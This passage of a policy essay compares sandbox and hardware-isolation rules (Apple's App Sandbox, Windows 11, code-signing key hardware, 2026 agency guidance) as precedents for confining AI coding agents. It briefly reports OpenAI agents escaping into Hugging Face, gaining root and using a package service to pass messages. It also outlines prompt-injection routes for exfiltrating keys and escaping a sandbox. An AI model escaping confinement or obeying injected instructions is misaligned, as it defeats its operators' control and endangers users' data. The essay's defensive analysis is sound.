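To deal with configurations that nobody had evaluated, the Department of Defense also required an official to approve each system in the place where it would operate, after a risk analysis and a review of its safeguards. The official had to approve it again after any change that affected security, and at least every three years. For an agent, this would rightly mean examining the virtual machine together with its network rules, shared folders and credentials, but it would be slow and expensive for a small firm whose agent gets a new tool every week.

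A quicker version would use short tests like those that replaced the big evaluations. An operator could place a dummy password file on the host and a forbidden address on the network, then check after every update that code in the agent's environment can't reach either one. These tests take minutes and check the system the operator actually runs. But they find only the failures that somebody thought to test for. Cowork, for example, would have passed a test of forbidden addresses on the day its documents leaked.

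## Apple's sandbox rule for Mac apps and Microsoft's hardware rule for Windows 11

The owner of a platform can enforce a security rule more directly than the US government, which had to examine products that other companies built. The owner decides which programs its store sells or which computers its operating system supports. In 2012, Apple began to require a sandbox for new apps in the Mac App Store. In 2021, Microsoft announced that Windows 11 would require a security chip and a fairly recent processor.

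### How a Mac app declares its access

Apple's rule requires an operating-system sandbox, not a virtual machine. The Mac's kernel enforces it with Seatbelt, which also confines Claude Code's shell commands on Macs. Apple's *App Sandbox* states that the aim is to contain the damage if an attacker compromises an app. A sandboxed app starts with access to a private folder, called its container, and little else. It can also open files that the user clearly means it to use, such as one picked in an Open dialog, according to Apple's *App Sandbox Temporary Exception Entitlements*.

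For anything more, the developer lists entitlements in a file that goes with the app. An entitlement is a named permission, such as permission to use the camera, and Apple's *Enabling App Sandbox* explains that each one is off until the developer turns it on. If an attacker later takes over the app through a flaw, the kernel still refuses requests that the entitlements don't cover. The Eclectic Light Company's *The app sandbox* (2023) describes an app that gains access first to the Pictures folder and then to the camera, and observes that its sandbox becomes less effective as its list of entitlements grows.

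Apple created temporary exceptions for apps that needed access no ordinary entitlement offered. A developer could request an exception that let an app read a particular folder outside its container or send commands to a particular program. In its *FAQs on App Sandboxing* (2012), Apple asked developers to justify the exceptions when they submitted an app, and said it would consider them case by case.

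Apple first set the sandboxing deadline for November 2011. It moved the date to 1 March 2012, as MacRumors reported in *Mac App Store Sandboxing Requirement Pushed to March as Uncertainty Looms* (2011). It then moved the date to 1 June, according to MacRumors' *Apple Extends Deadline for Sandboxing of Mac App Store Apps* (2012). Even then, the rule covered only new apps. Apps already in the store could stay without a sandbox and receive bug fixes, and apps sold anywhere else were exempt.

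### The tools that left

The best-documented complaints came from companies that make tools for programmers. Atlassian's *Between a rock and a hard place* (2012) explained why the company would stop updating SourceTree, its program for managing versions of source code, through the store. SourceTree lists a programmer's projects and shows the state of each. In the sandbox as it then worked, the app would lose access to most project folders whenever it restarted. It also could not read the programmer's login keys for code servers, which are stored in the home folder outside the sandbox, or open Terminal, the Mac's command-line program, at a project's folder. Users could no longer type or paste a folder's location.

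Temporary exceptions would have solved some of these problems. But Atlassian expected to have to argue for them at every review, with reviewers it had found inconsistent, and Apple had said it would eventually withdraw them. Atlassian still called sandboxing a good idea, but complained that Apple had designed the sandbox for programs that do little besides edit documents.

Just after Atlassian published this, and less than two weeks before the March deadline, Apple documented a way for apps to keep their access to folders after a restart. Apple was asking developers to comply while it was still building the permissions they needed, which probably explains both the postponements and some of the anger.

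Panic, a small company, spent more than a year trying to fit its web-development program, Coda, into the sandbox. In *Coda 2.5 and the Mac App Store* (2014), the company described Coda as "something of a sandboxing worst-case scenario" and thanked Apple for suggesting workarounds and exemptions. Panic withdrew the new version because it ran out of time, not because Apple rejected it. According to Cabel Sasser's *The 2014 Panic Report*, Coda would have lost its built-in command line, its access to databases on the user's own Mac and its ability to edit files as the administrator if it had stayed in the Mac App Store.

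Bare Bones Software took its text editor, BBEdit, out of the store in the same year, but sandboxing was only one of several reasons, none of them decisive by itself. *BBEdit at Max Q* reports that the company's founder, Rich Siegel, also listed the lack of contact with customers and faults in Apple's submission tools among his frustrations (Snell, 2014).

Leaving the store did Panic little harm. Sasser compared September 2014, when Coda was in the store, with November, when it was not. Panic sold a couple of hundred fewer copies, but its revenue from Coda rose by about 44%. Panic had also ended a sale, which raised the price from $79 to $99, and no longer paid Apple's 30% commission, so it received $99 for a copy that would have brought in about $55 through the store. The increase therefore doesn't show that customers preferred the unsandboxed version. Sasser added that an unknown company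 would have found it much harder to leave, so the rule probably constrained newcomers more than established developers.

### Coming back with the doors open

Panic and Bare Bones returned to the Mac App Store after Apple released macOS Mojave in 2018. MacRumors' *BBEdit Returns to Mac App Store* (2019) lists Microsoft Office and Adobe Lightroom among the well-known apps that also did so.

Panic had kept version 5 of Transmit, its file-transfer program, out of the Mac App Store. In a statement reproduced in Pixel Envy's *Transmit 5, the Mac App Store, and Privileged File Operations*, Sasser explained that he doubted the program would work well enough in the sandbox and doubted that Apple cared much about the store. macOS Mojave later added a permission to edit files that belong to another account. With that permission, the store version of Transmit lost only its command for opening Terminal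 and, according to Panic, a few minor things.

Apple's sandbox rule still relied heavily on exceptions. Michael Tsai's blog (2018) relays developer Max Seelemann's complaint that, six years into the rule, a decent file-transfer program needed six different kinds of "temporary" exception.

Bare Bones Software's *BBEdit 12.6 Release Notes* explain that the editor often needs files the user has not opened, such as a project's settings or version-control records. When BBEdit first starts, it therefore asks the user for the same access it would have without a sandbox. Siegel said in a Bare Bones Software press release (2019) that sandboxing had real benefits, but that his customers often pushed it to its limits.

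Michael Tsai, a Mac developer, found in *BBEdit 12.6 to Return to the Mac App Store* (2019) that a single click by the user gave BBEdit lasting access to every disk on the Mac. He called this "kind of security theater". He trusted BBEdit, which he had used for almost 25 years, but he doubted that most users would understand what they were agreeing to, and macOS gave them no way to see which apps had kept access to which folders. Bare Bones assured users that this did not compromise their security in any way, which is fair if the comparison is with the unsandboxed BBEdit they already had. But if an attacker takes over an app that has permission to open every file, the sandbox can't protect the files.

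Tsai also wondered whether any developer could now ask for access to the whole disk, or only one for whom Apple's reviewers were willing to make an exception. A reader warned others not to try. Bare Bones Software's *Mac App Store FAQs for BBEdit Customers* mention many conversations with Apple before BBEdit returned to the store. A smaller company might not have been able to arrange those conversations.

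### The Macs and apps outside the rule

Apple's rule covered only apps sold in its store, so developers could still sell unsandboxed Mac apps from their own websites. The apps that left the store were also the ones with the widest access, which an attacker would most like to control. Coda's users were no safer after it left the store, even if every new app there had a sandbox.

In 2017 attackers stole the source code of several of Panic's apps after someone at the company installed an infected copy of HandBrake, a free video converter. In the forum thread *Source code for several Panic apps stolen via HandBrake malware attack*, one reader blames the theft on HandBrake's absence from the store. The reader has a point, but Apple would also have reviewed a store copy and delivered it from its own servers, which might have stopped the infected version before any sandbox mattered. The theft therefore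 supports controlling where software comes from at least as much as confining it.

The rule still keeps some kinds of new app out of the store. In Steinhorst's *Unable to submit my macOS window‑manager app*, a developer whose program arranges other programs' windows asks how to get it accepted, and an Apple engineer replies that he has no good news. In *Mac App Store submission rejected for missing sandbox*, another developer asks whether a similar app is in the store only because it predates the rule. The engineer says he cannot speak for the reviewers, but confirms that sandboxed apps cannot use the accessibility functions such a program needs. If the developer's guess is right, the exemption for old apps now protects those apps from new competitors.

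In November 2025, the developer of CodeFrog wrote in *Why can’t sandboxed mac app store apps have full disk access* that the store version of his app could not start auggie, a command-line AI program. As a workaround, CodeFrog would ask for the user's name and password, log in to the same Mac as if it were a remote computer, and run auggie from there. The user would have to switch on remote login and give the login service access to the whole disk. He asked Apple's forum whether this was too insecure and whether he should sell the app outside the store, as Panic does with its newer code editor, Nova.

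Selling the app outside the Mac App Store would be safer, because an unsandboxed app can run the AI program without collecting anyone's password or opening a login service that attackers could try. A developer who followed the letter of Apple's rule would therefore have left the user less safe than one who ignored it.

### What Windows 11 isolates

Microsoft applied its rule to the computer instead of the program. Dark Reading's *New CPU Baseline for Windows 11 Will Ensure Better Security, Microsoft Says* describes the required chip, a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) 2.0, as a secure store for keys and other secrets that the computer uses to authenticate itself at start-up. With few exceptions, the processor must be an eighth-generation or later Intel model, or an AMD model of similar age. Microsoft's *Windows 11 System Requirements* lists security, reliability and compatibility as aims.

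Microsoft chose these processors largely for a feature called virtualization-based security. ThreatDown's *Windows 11 is out. Is it any good for security?* explains that the feature runs Windows on top of a hypervisor, which can isolate small areas of memory from Windows as it would isolate two virtual machines from each other. Windows can store login secrets and run security checks in these areas.

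Suppose an attacker has taken over the Windows kernel through a faulty driver and wants to load more code into it. Without the feature, the attacker can use the kernel to mark any memory as executable. With the code-integrity part of the feature on, a program in the protected area first checks that the new code has a valid signature. The hypervisor lets the processor execute the code in the kernel only if it passes this check. It does this by changing the second address table, which the attacker can't alter even with full control of Windows.

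Virtualization-based security provides hardware-enforced isolation on ordinary desktop computers, but it isolates a few secrets and checks, whereas a microVM isolates the risky program itself. Ordinary programs stay outside the isolated area with the user's files, so a coding agent on a Windows 11 laptop can still read the developer's documents and upload them. If a rule for agents required only "virtualization-based security", someone could comply by buying a new laptop, without confining the agent.

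### Slower chips and excluded computers

David Weston, who was responsible for Windows security at Microsoft, told CRN in *Windows 11 Security* that Intel's eighth-generation chips could run the feature automatically and still perform well. Older chips can often run it too, but more slowly. The check on kernel code works best when the second table can hold separate permissions for the kernel and for ordinary programs. On processors without this ability, the hypervisor has to imitate it in software. Newer chips also lose some speed, by an amount that depends on the program. Microsoft's cutoff avoided the worst slowdowns but left owners of older computers facing the price of a replacement.

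According to B2B Cyber Security's *Windows 11 makes a PC safer*, written before the release, most computers then running Windows 10 could not upgrade to Windows 11. ThreatDown expected the hardware requirement to seem strict only for a short time, because people replace their computers, and the share of computers it excludes will have shrunk since.

After feedback from people testing Windows 11, Microsoft relaxed its hardware requirements only slightly in August 2021. Its *Update on Windows 11 minimum system requirements* added a few seventh-generation Intel chips, which BetaNews' *Microsoft updates the Windows 11 minimum system requirements* lists. One of them, the Core 7820HQ, qualified only in selected computers with modern drivers, including Microsoft's own Surface Studio 2. The driver condition had a technical basis, but the exception was bound to look convenient because it covered one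 of Microsoft's own products. BetaNews adds that people could get round the requirements anyway. Digital Trends' *Microsoft won’t back down on Windows 11’s biggest hurdle* reports that the company later refused to relax them further.

### The 60% claim

Most of the evidence that these requirements made people safer comes from Microsoft. It says that a combination of features reduced malware by 60% "on tested devices". They include virtualization-based security, its check on kernel code, disk encryption, a check on the software that starts the computer, and Windows Hello, which replaces passwords with a face, a fingerprint or a PIN. The figure doesn't show how much the hypervisor contributed. *Spotlight on Security*, from AV-Comparatives, an independent laboratory that tests security software, repeats the 60% but attributes it to Microsoft's research, so it isn't a second measurement.

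Even a reliable measure of how much the security features help would overstate the benefit of requiring them. Windows 10 could already run virtualization-based security on suitable computers, and Microsoft could have turned it on by default wherever the processor handled it well and let everyone else upgrade without it. The hardware requirement added a smaller benefit, which was that Microsoft and other software makers could count on every supported computer having the features.

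The cut-off also caused problems for owners of excluded computers, and these grew when Microsoft ended normal support for Windows 10 in October 2025. Owners could enrol for another year of security updates, buy a new machine, move to another operating system, install Windows 11 against Microsoft's advice, or keep using a computer that no longer received fixes.

The harm from excluding older computers depends on how many stay on Windows 10 without updates. Suppose 60 of 100 computers cannot upgrade, and a tenth of all computers would otherwise catch malware in a year. If Microsoft's figure of 60% fewer infections is right, the 40 that upgrade have 1.6 infections instead of 4, a gain of 2.4. The other 60 would have had 6 infections, so a 40% rise from going without updates would cancel the gain. If 40 of those 60 are replaced with computers that run Windows 11, infections on the remaining 20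 would have to rise by 240% to cancel the larger gain. Apart from Microsoft's 60%, these numbers are made up, but they suggest that the four years between the release of Windows 11 and the end of support for Windows 10 made the rule much easier to defend.

### Exceptions against a cut-off

Apple's exceptions let it keep apps that a rigid rule would have driven out, and it learned from developers' complaints which permissions were missing. But reviewers had discretion over exceptions, so developers could not be sure what they would allow. Access also grew through a series of individually reasonable requests, until BBEdit could access the whole disk from inside its sandbox.

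Microsoft's rule is much easier to check than Apple's, because an installer can look for the chip and read the processor's model without a reviewer having to make a judgment. But the rule doesn't vary with need. A computer used for writing letters must meet the same requirements as one that holds a hospital's records, and the rule excludes an older processor even if its owner would accept the slowdown.

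Apple could change its sandbox in a software update, but an update can't give an old processor new features, so hardware rules need longer notice. Because of Microsoft's rule, every computer that officially supports Windows 11 has the processor features that a virtual machine needs, so requiring a virtual machine for desktop agents would exclude far fewer people now than in 2021. Those features may still be turned off, as some users of Claude Cowork discovered.

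### Why agents resemble SourceTree

Apps that edit one document at a time fitted into Apple's sandbox fairly easily, but SourceTree, Coda and BBEdit did not, because people used them to work across many folders and control other programs. A coding agent needs nearly everything on Atlassian's list, including login keys, the command line and folders that nobody has explicitly opened. Its makers have the same reasons to ask for blanket access or to sell outside any app store that refuses it. Most coding agents have never needed an app store, since programmers install them from the command line.

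Apple's willingness to give BBEdit, a text editor, access to a whole disk is a poor precedent for agents. BBEdit does what its user tells it, so a 25-year record of safe use is a sensible reason to trust it with that access. Wide access is more dangerous for an agent, which can work well for months and then be compromised by a prompt injection.

On the other hand, a microVM restricts software less than Apple's sandbox does. In the sandbox, SourceTree would have needed a temporary exception just to open Terminal, whereas an agent in a microVM can run commands and install software freely. Exceptions will pile up only for things that have to stay outside the microVM, mainly the user's own files, Mac or Windows programs, and accounts on other services. They will take the form of shared folders and logins. An operator who makes these exceptions should at least keep a current list where the user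 can see and revoke them, which Tsai found missing on the Mac.

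## The rule that code-signing keys be kept in hardware

Since June 2023, the CA/Browser Forum has required software publishers to keep their code-signing keys in certified hardware. The forum is a voluntary group of companies that issue digital certificates and companies whose software relies on them. Unlike Apple and Microsoft, which each set rules for a platform they owned, it owns no platform. Its rule protects a key instead of confining a program, but it is the closest precedent for requiring hardware isolation for AI agents because it made a hardware boundary compulsory across an industry.

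### What a signing key does

Code signing lets a computer check who published a program and whether anyone has altered it since. The publisher proves its identity to a certificate issuer and receives a certificate that ties its name to a pair of keys, one public and one private. It then computes a hash of the program, a short number that changes if any part of the file changes, and signs the hash with the private key. Windows uses the public key to check the signature and warns the user if the signature is missing or invalid.

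Anyone who copies a publisher's private key can sign malware in that publisher's name. The makers of Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, signed its device drivers with keys stolen from two Taiwanese semiconductor companies. The valid signatures got the worm past Windows and antivirus checks.

The owner of a stolen key may not notice the theft. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, examined 3.2 million signed malicious Windows files. They found that 78% of certificates with stolen keys were still used to sign harmless software afterwards. Malware signed with a stolen key went undetected by VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs, for an average of 66 days. The average was 25 days if the attacker had obtained a certificate by posing as a real company or person, and 39 days if the attacker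 had invented the identity.

### A failed vote, a new draft and a delay

Before the rule, the Forum required certified hardware only for extended-validation (EV) certificates, which involve a stricter identity check. Publishers with ordinary certificates could generate their keys in software. Morton (2022), who works for the certificate issuer Entrust, warned in *CA/Browser Forum Updates Requirements for Code Signing Certificate Private Keys* that such keys were easy to pass around.

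In February 2022 Microsoft proposed requiring hardware for both kinds. Five issuers and Microsoft itself voted against the proposal (Morton, *VOTING Results*, 2022). The problem was unclear drafting. GlobalSign, another issuer, asked whether a "hosted" hardware module included a USB token and whether the draft banned the older methods (Morton, *VOTING BEGINS*, 2022). A rule for agents would need to define carefully what counts as running inside a virtual machine.

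A revised text, the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot CSC-13* (2022), passed five weeks later with seven issuers and Microsoft in favour and nobody against. The rule was due to start on 15 November 2022, but the Forum's *Ballot CSC-17* (2022) moved the date to 1 June 2023 to give everyone about a year's notice. In *The CA/Browser Forum Won’t Yet Require HSMs Yet, But You Should*, Seltzer (2022) advised publishers not to wait. He was writing for Venafi, which sells protection for signing keys, but he was right that any publisher could already use the hardware.

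The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Code Signing Baseline Requirements* (2026) currently requires publishers to keep their keys in a hardware module certified to at least Level 2 of FIPS 140-2, a US government standard for cryptographic hardware, or to Common Criteria EAL 4+. A publisher can use its own module, such as a USB token, rent one in the cloud, or have a signing service hold the key. A signing service must meet FIPS Level 3 or EAL 4+, and must use multi-factor or server-to-server authentication to verify whoever requests a signature. The higher FIPS level makes sense because one failure at a signing service could harm many publishers. A rule for agents could similarly set a stricter standard for a shared cloud host than for a firm's own server.

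The issuer must verify that the publisher uses hardware rather than rely on the publisher's promise. It can ship a module with the key already inside, or it can accept an audit or a key attestation, which is a statement backed by the module's manufacturer that the key was created in the hardware and cannot leave it. At first an issuer could also use its own method if it proposed that method to the Forum by June 2023. The current list of methods omits this option, whereas some of Apple's "temporary" exceptions were still in use six years after its sandbox rule began.

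### Enforcement without a law

Makers of operating systems enforce the Forum's rules, since the Forum cannot fine anyone. They keep lists of the issuers they trust, known as root stores, and require issuers to meet the Forum's requirements to be listed. An issuer that ignores the hardware rule risks losing its place. Windows would then treat software from that issuer's customers as coming from an unknown developer, and those customers would have to switch to another issuer. A publisher that refuses to use hardware cannot get a certificate from any issuer that follows the rule.

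This arrangement needs far less inspection than the American C2 scheme did. Zhao and colleagues found abused certificates from 46 issuers, so a company like Microsoft has dozens of issuers to watch, and those issuers check the publishers. The rule also does not cover certificates that a company issues to itself for internal software.

Microsoft has a lot of influence over the Forum's signing rules. It proposed the hardware requirement, was the only software maker to vote on it, and now sells a signing service. Issuers sell certificates and can also sell hosted signing. The publishers who buy these products had no vote. This is a reason to check claims about the rule's benefits against independent research, though it doesn't make the rule a bad one.

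Agents have no equivalent of the root store. A programmer can install an agent from the command line, and no operating system checks whether it is running in a virtual machine. The nearest substitute would be a company whose service the agent needs, such as its model provider. That company could refuse to issue a login until it received proof of what environment the agent was running in, much as AWS's confidential sandboxes can withhold secrets.

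### Tokens, build servers and prices

A USB token suits a developer who signs a new version every few months, but it works badly for automated builds. Many companies compile and sign their software on rented cloud servers, sometimes several times a day, with nobody there to plug in a token or type its PIN. The Forum's rule also accepts cloud modules and signing services, so these companies have a strong reason to move to hosted signing.

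Shorter certificate lifetimes add to that reason. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot CSC-31* (2025) cut the maximum life of a signing certificate from 39 months to 460 days, starting in March 2026. In *Understanding the New Code-Signing Certificate Validity Change*, written for DigiCert, one of the largest issuers, Coclin (2025) presents the change as a way to encourage automation.

Zhao and colleagues report that DigiCert charged $539 for a one-year certificate and $1,536 for a three-year one. Three one-year certificates therefore cost only $81 more than one three-year certificate, so renewing the certificate and its hardware more often is probably a bigger burden than the extra fee. An open-source project with no income may find $539 a year too much, in which case its users will see a warning when they install its software. The prices do not list the hardware and the identity check separately,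 so they do not show how much of the cost the 2023 rule added.

### Did key theft fall?

It is too early to say whether the hardware rule has reduced key theft. Zhao and colleagues count the rule among the notable improvements since 2017, but they did not compare theft before and after it took effect. Their newest samples date from October 2024, only 16 months after the deadline. A certificate issued just before the deadline could last 39 months, so some publishers could legitimately keep keys in software until about the end of August 2026.

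There is also little evidence on how attackers came to have the certificates they used. Of 11,797 certificates from trusted issuers that had signed malware, only 536 could be classified. Attackers had stolen the key in 238 of those cases and had obtained the certificate under a stolen or invented identity in the other 298. The classification depends on the reasons issuers gave for revoking certificates. Issuers had revoked fewer than one in five of the 11,797, mostly without giving a reason, so the true proportions could be quite different.

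Certificates obtained under false identities became noticeably more common between 2012 and 2024. Most of that period came before the hardware rule, so the rule probably isn't the main cause. Weak checks by issuers are a more likely cause. After Sectigo, a large issuer, revoked two certificates that an attacker had used to sign malware, the attacker obtained 16 more from it under fake identities.

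The rule may help even if it pushes attackers from theft to fraud. As an invented example, suppose attackers sign 100 pieces of malware a year, 40 with stolen keys and 60 with certificates obtained under stolen identities. The rule prevents 36 of the 40 thefts, but in 24 of those cases the attacker uses a stolen identity instead, so the total falls only to 88. If the study's average detection times apply, though, the combined time that the malware goes undetected falls by 43%, from 4,140 days to 2,364. A security measure can therefore be worth having even if most attackers find a way around it, provided that the alternative is worse for them. The detection times, however, come from the small group of certificates for which the cause of the abuse is known.

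### Valid signatures for the wrong people

Zhao and colleagues found unusually little abuse of Microsoft's own certificates and suggested that its controls might be highly effective. Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) describes a criminal group that had evaded those controls since at least May 2025. The group opened hundreds of accounts and subscriptions on Microsoft's cloud and used Artifact Signing, the company's hosted signing service, to create over 1,000 certificates. Microsoft thinks the group very likely used stolen identities from the United States and Canada to pass the identity checks.

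Other criminals paid the group thousands of dollars to have their malware signed. One customer distributed a fake Microsoft Teams installer that gave attackers lasting remote access to victims' computers and in some cases led to ransomware. Each certificate was valid for only 72 hours, which would have sharply limited the use of a copied key. But a signature with a trusted timestamp remains valid after the certificate expires, so Microsoft still had to revoke the certificates. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026), the group kept adapting as Microsoft closed accounts, and in February 2026 it moved its operation to virtual machines hosted by another company.

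Microsoft's account contains no evidence that the group extracted a key. The hardware protected the keys but did not prevent the abuse. The high price of signatures does suggest that most criminals found them hard to get, so identity checks and revocation were doing some good.

DigiCert had a different failure in April 2026. According to the timeline in Borecraft, security software blocked the attackers' first four attempts to infect a support analyst's computer, but the fifth succeeded. HEAL Security explains that support staff could see the activation codes for EV certificates that DigiCert had approved but not yet delivered. With one of those codes, an attacker could collect a valid certificate meant for somebody else. DigiCert revoked 60 certificates in four days. EV certificates had required keys to be kept in hardware even before 2023, but the attackers did not need to break into a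 publisher's module if they could activate a new certificate themselves.

In the largest recent example, the keys signed transfers of money instead of software. Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, lost more than $6 billion in October 2026. Trail of Bits (2026), in *After Binance, check what your signing systems can approve*, relays the exchange's finding that an attacker used stolen credentials, an internal AI tool and other means to gain access to the service that signs transfers from its wallets. Binance had reported no evidence that the wallets' private keys leaked. Trail of Bits concludes that an attacker who controls a server allowed to request signatures can abuse the key without stealing it. One kind of signature authorised the attacker's code to move money out of a wallet repeatedly, including deposits that arrived after the first theft.

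These cases show that a key can still be misused when it is safe from copying. They are not evidence that hardware made misuse more common, since fraudulent certificates existed long before the rule and the Binance keys were not code-signing keys.

### What the module cannot judge

A signing module can't distinguish a text editor from ransomware. It usually receives only a hash of the program, which doesn't show what the program does. It can check that a request comes from someone with the right login, and it will then sign whatever that person submits.

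An agent's credentials raise the same problem. Ghosh's system keeps the real key on the host, so an agent in his virtual machine cannot steal it, but the agent can still make any request the key permits. Trail of Bits recommends that an independent system verify the details of each transaction. It also suggests a test in which the operator uses the access a compromised machine would have to attempt an unapproved action, then confirms that no usable signature results. An operator of agents could run a similar test by trying to delete a live database with the agent's own credentials. A rule that required only a hypervisor would not prompt anyone to run that test.

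Keys are also easier to isolate than agents. A signing key is a number a few thousand bits long, and it never needs to leave the module. An agent's workspace contains source files, packages and half-finished work, and much of it has to cross the boundary for the agent to be useful. Each crossing could let data leak, as Anthropic found when documents left Cowork through a permitted destination. An agent's credentials are the part of its set-up most like a signing key, and they can stay outside the workspace permanently. The Forum's rule is therefore a better precedent for requiring operators to keep credentials out of an agent's reach than for requiring them to put the whole agent in a virtual machine.

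Compliance is also easier to check for a key than for an agent's isolation. If a module's manufacturer attests that a key can't be exported, that remains true for as long as the key exists, unless someone finds a flaw in the module. But an agent's virtual machine could be properly closed off when inspected, and its owner could share a home folder with it later that day.

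## What governments and security bodies ask for now

Official texts on AI agents are much less specific than the CA/Browser Forum's rule, which names the kind of certified hardware a publisher must use. By December 2026, several governments had published advice on agents, and the European Union had passed a law that will cover some of them. None of the texts described below requires an agent to run behind hardware-enforced isolation. They call for limited permissions, controlled connections, monitoring and human approval, and mostly leave the choice of sandbox to whoever runs the agent.

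### Advice from six agencies

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026) is the most detailed official advice on deploying agents. The directorate wrote it with the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom and two American agencies, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The advice is for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and industry.

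Isolation has its own heading in the part on deployment. The agencies ask operators to apply it "where possible" and list three practices: isolating systems and dividing them into segments to limit how far a failure can spread, putting high-risk agents in separate domains, and keeping agents in enclaves from which they can't write to logs. The agencies don't define "domain" or "enclave". A firm could claim to follow all three with a microVM for each agent, with containers, or with separate cloud accounts and a firewall.

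The agencies mention sandboxing three times. They recommend sandboxes for testing an agent before it goes into production. They also suggest sandboxing and restricted programming interfaces to limit what an agent can do while an operator introduces it in stages. In an appendix on groundwork, they advise building the system's infrastructure in a "secure, sandboxed environment". They don't specify what kind of sandbox to use, and they never mention virtual machines, hypervisors or containers in the guidance.

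The agencies list three practices on isolation, compared with ten on privileges and authentication and 14 on monitoring and auditing. Their examples help explain the difference. In one, a malicious insider asks an agent that installs software updates to clear the firewall logs as well, and the agent does so because its permissions allow it. Running that agent in a virtual machine would not prevent this, since the agent needs access to the company's devices to do its job. In another, an attacker takes over a scheduling component used by a customer support agent, exploits permissions the agent had stored, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Separate virtual machines might slow the last step, but only if the operator also restricted what the agents could send one another.

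None of the five examples involves code breaking out of the machine it runs on. That may be partly because the agencies were writing two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They also seem to have been thinking more about agents that work through business systems, such as email and payments, than about coding agents that write and run their own programs. A list written for coding agents today might include more about the boundary around the code.

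The agencies' general advice is stricter than any rule about sandboxes. They tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. If an operator followed this advice, a virtual machine would have much less to protect. But ignoring the advice breaks no law, and the text carries a disclaimer that the material is general and that the agencies accept no liability for anyone's reliance on it.

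### Why NVIDIA puts the network first

NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks systems to find weaknesses, went further than the six agencies by ranking its controls. Its *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* (January 2026) lists three as mandatory: controlling outbound connections, blocking the agent from writing files outside its workspace, and blocking it from changing configuration files anywhere. Virtualization is in a second list, of recommended controls. The guidance has no legal force, and the team tells readers to adapt the lists to their own use and risk tolerance.

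The order follows from the team's main worry, prompt injection. Suppose a coding agent reads a bug report containing hidden instructions. If the agent can connect anywhere, the attacker can have it upload the developer's login keys or open a connection that lets the attacker run commands on the developer's machine. Neither requires a software flaw. If the agent can write outside its workspace, it can add a line to a file that the developer's command line runs at start-up, and the attacker's code will run outside the sandbox the next time the developer opens a terminal. Configuration files are dangerous for the same reason, and a malicious one in a shared code repository can affect everyone who downloads the project.

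In all these cases the attacker uses features that are working as designed. Breaking out through the kernel requires an unpatched flaw and code that exploits it. The red team therefore puts the simple attacks, which it has seen in practice, first and lists kernel flaws among the dangers that remain once the mandatory controls are in place.

Overhead does not explain virtualization's lower place, as the team observes that it is often small compared with the time an agent spends waiting for a model. The team recommends keeping agents off the host's kernel at all times. It prefers gVisor to a fully shared kernel but thinks gVisor's guarantees may be weaker than a virtual machine's.

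One weakness in this ranking is that the mandatory controls need something to enforce them. The team wants the operating system to do it, because an agent can easily get round checks inside its own application, for example by having a permitted program start a forbidden one. But an agent that takes over the host's kernel can remove the operating system's limits. Ghosh's design avoids this by enforcing them outside a virtual machine. As agents get better at exploiting kernels, the mandatory controls may work only if the recommended one is also in place.

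The OpenAI incident six months later still mostly supports the red team's ordering, because OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a permitted service before any of them gained root access on a virtual machine. The team also advises operators to let a sandbox look up domain names only through trusted servers, which addresses the kind of route an OpenAI agent found in September.

Red Hat's *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes* (Geiger, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's OpenShell catches data on its way out but can't stop a kernel exploit, while Red Hat's own sandboxed containers isolate a kernel exploit but don't filter the network. Red Hat sells software for running containers, so it has an interest in recommending both tools, but the division between them matches the host and network boundaries that Prasakis draws.

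The red team relies on human approval for unusual actions, and wants a new approval each time because one legitimate approval could otherwise let a later attack through. Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts suggests that human approval is the weakest part of the scheme. The team partly allows for this by wanting companies to set lists of forbidden files and destinations that no user can override, and by wanting no one to be able to approve an agent's changes to its own configuration.

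### NIST's unfinished work on agents

NIST is the US body most likely to turn such advice into a detailed standard. In January and February 2026 it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative and asked the public how to secure agents. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the questions covered human oversight, secure development, monitoring, and how attackers can exploit agents. Comments closed on 9 March. NIST also took comments until 2 April on a separate paper about how to identify agents and authorise their actions, and planned sessions that month on barriers to adoption in finance, health care and education.

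The paper on identity drew more than 600 responses and has led to the most guidance so far. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* describes the principles that NIST published on 27 October. Under them, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to revoke, and it should leave a record of its actions that it can't alter. NIST concedes that current technology can't fully meet all ten principles, and a practical guide is still to come. The principles address the risk from an agent's credentials, which running the agent in a virtual machine doesn't reduce.

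Isolation would more naturally belong in NIST's control overlays. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of security controls, which NIST makes by adapting a general baseline to a particular use. An overlay for agents could therefore say that a certain kind of agent needs its own kernel. NIST proposed overlays for single agents and for groups of agents in August 2025. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a project page last updated on 20 October 2026, lists only that proposal and a January outline for predictive AI. It lists no draft for agents. (An executive order of 29 September told US agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", which is why the titles changed.)

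Two other efforts are at an early stage. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and ways to reduce them, which is meant to give later standards a common vocabulary. Comments are open until 18 December. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports plans for a task group on what agents can do and how to monitor and contain them. As of December 2026, regulators have no finished American standard to copy for isolating agents.

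### Practices for the laboratories

Three months after the Hugging Face intrusion, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test the most capable agents. The practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

The technical controls closely resemble fixes for what went wrong at OpenAI. The agencies say agents should have only the access their task needs. Agents should communicate with one another only through intended channels, which would rule out using a package service as a message board. Network access should be limited to a strict list of destinations where possible, and should pass through a monitored gateway. The agencies also want operators to use single-use infrastructure where they can, discarding each environment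 after one job. Either a new microVM or a new container for every run would satisfy this.

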